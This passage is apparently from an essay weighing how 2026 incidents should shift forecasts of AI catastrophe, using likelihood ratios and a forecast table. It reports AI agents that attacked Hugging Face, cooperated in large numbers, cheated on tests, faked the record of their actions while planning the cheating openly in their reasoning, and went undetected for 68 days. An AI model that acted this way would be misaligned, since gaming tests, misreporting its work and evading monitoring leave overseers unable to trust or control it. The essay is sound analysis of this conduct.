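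The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did many things that people do. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe them debating, pressuring one another, choosing leaders and making sacrifices for the group. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes its own models' break-ins to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, faults that also sound human. More strangely, agents went to great lengths to fake the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, even though they openly discussed the cheating there and a scorer with the full transcript could have read it.

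Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to describing such systems in human terms at all, because doing so hides other important issues. Looking for a motive may be a mistake if training has simply rewarded persistence and cheating. OpenAI largely explains the behaviour this way. It found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that training had then reinforced it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

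Almost any misbehaviour by an AI system trained on human writing can be called either "human" or "alien". It can count as human because human writing describes almost every kind of crime, and as alien if the word means only that the developers didn't want it. The label also matters less for the forecast than both sides suggest. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay points out that a superintelligent person with selfish preferences could also be disastrous. Similarly, if 700 human hackers had joined an attack they knew was wrong, their having human motives would not make people feel safer.

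### What would count against each side

Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable. They say the two didn't predict how easy it would be to make language models behave in a friendly way, and then claimed the theory had always been compatible with this. A commenter on their essay replies that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so it is unreasonable to demand to see them now.

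That is a fair answer about the danger itself, but it doesn't protect every use of the evidence. If seeing misbehaviour would raise a forecast, not seeing it has to lower the forecast. Suppose the alien-drives theory gives a 90% chance of serious misbehaviour by 2026, and the rival theory that AI is easy to make safe gives it 60%. The likelihood ratios are then

misbehaviour appears: 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 in favour of alien drives

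no misbehaviour appears: 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, or 4 to 1 against alien drives

With these invented numbers, the incidents support Yudkowsky and Soares only slightly, while having no incidents would have counted against them more strongly. They could say instead that both theories predicted misbehaviour equally well, but then their six examples would support neither theory. Likewise, if Barnett and colleagues count growing obedience from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that developers can make AI safe, they must count agents that knowingly ignore their instructions as evidence that developers can't, or at least haven't yet.

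Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of AI systems caught plotting to kill everyone as evidence against the theory, which suggests they would have to take it seriously if one were caught. The Hugging Face agents are not such a case, because they were plotting to pass a test.

A disproof that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept is harder to find, because their central prediction is about systems able to defeat humanity, and nobody has built one. As a good partial test, researchers could give increasingly capable systems what the systems believe is a real chance to gain power, and see whether they turn it down. Even a refusal would be weak evidence if a system might be waiting for a better chance. The alignment solution that would have reassured the worried group in 2023 would be an advance in theory, not an observation of how AI systems behave.

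### What strong evidence would do

The sceptics said METR's finding would raise their forecast tenfold, which means they were treating it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. The table shows how evidence of that strength, for or against catastrophe, would change other forecasts.

| Forecast before | After evidence of danger (odds × 10) | After reassurance (odds ÷ 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
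| 10% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91% |

People with forecasts in the middle should change them most, at least in percentage points. Somebody at 99% who hears very good news should fall only to about 91%, and somebody at 0.1% who hears very bad news should rise only to about 1%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring them to about 50% and 9%.

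Independent evidence is hard to find. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened mostly in hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and both companies train their agents to persist at difficult tasks. Treating each incident as a separate factor of 10 would count the same cause several times.

A ratio of 10 also seems too high for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notes that researchers saw AI systems cheat for rewards a decade ago, so even an optimist should have expected some cheating on impossible tasks. The cooperation among hundreds of agents and the slow detection were more surprising. If an attack like this is about twice as probable in a world heading for catastrophe, a 0.1% forecast of catastrophe rises to 0.2%, a 10% forecast to 18% and a 99% forecast to 99.5%.

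### How people changed their forecasts

Few well-known forecasters have given a number both before and after the incidents. Hinton has, and his estimate barely changed. In August 2026, after OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack, he gave 10% to 20%, about the same as before. A real change could fit within that range, because going from 10% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.25. But a ratio of 10 would have taken him from 15% to 64%, so he evidently didn't consider the news that strong.

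Carlsmith's increase from 5% to more than 10% implies a ratio of at least 2.1, but it came long before any of these incidents. Anthropic changed its assessment in words instead of numbers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Others say they have become more worried, but not by how much. Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI, but has taken extinction more seriously since learning the details of the Hugging Face attack and reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post about the book that he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares had, and that the least he could do was update his views.

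In two other cases, people's conduct seems to have mattered at least as much as the behaviour of AI systems. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* accuses OpenAI of disclosing things only when outsiders forced it to, and concludes that companies like it can't regulate themselves. Marcus, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, had thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely", partly because he didn't expect AI to be malicious any time soon. He became more worried about what might happen if power, recklessness, incompetence and indifference came together. This is a reasonable response to the incidents, because the 68 days before the alert directly tested how well a leading company watches its own systems, while the behaviour of OpenAI's agents revealed little about what a superintelligence would want.

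These examples probably exaggerate how much opinion has moved, because people whose forecasts haven't changed have less reason to write about them. Changes are also hardest to see at the extremes. Yudkowsky's published figures of 99% and 99.5% differ by a likelihood ratio of 2, but most readers would treat them as the same number. LeCun usually gives no number, so if the events of 2026 had raised his forecast from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, he could still say he isn't worried.
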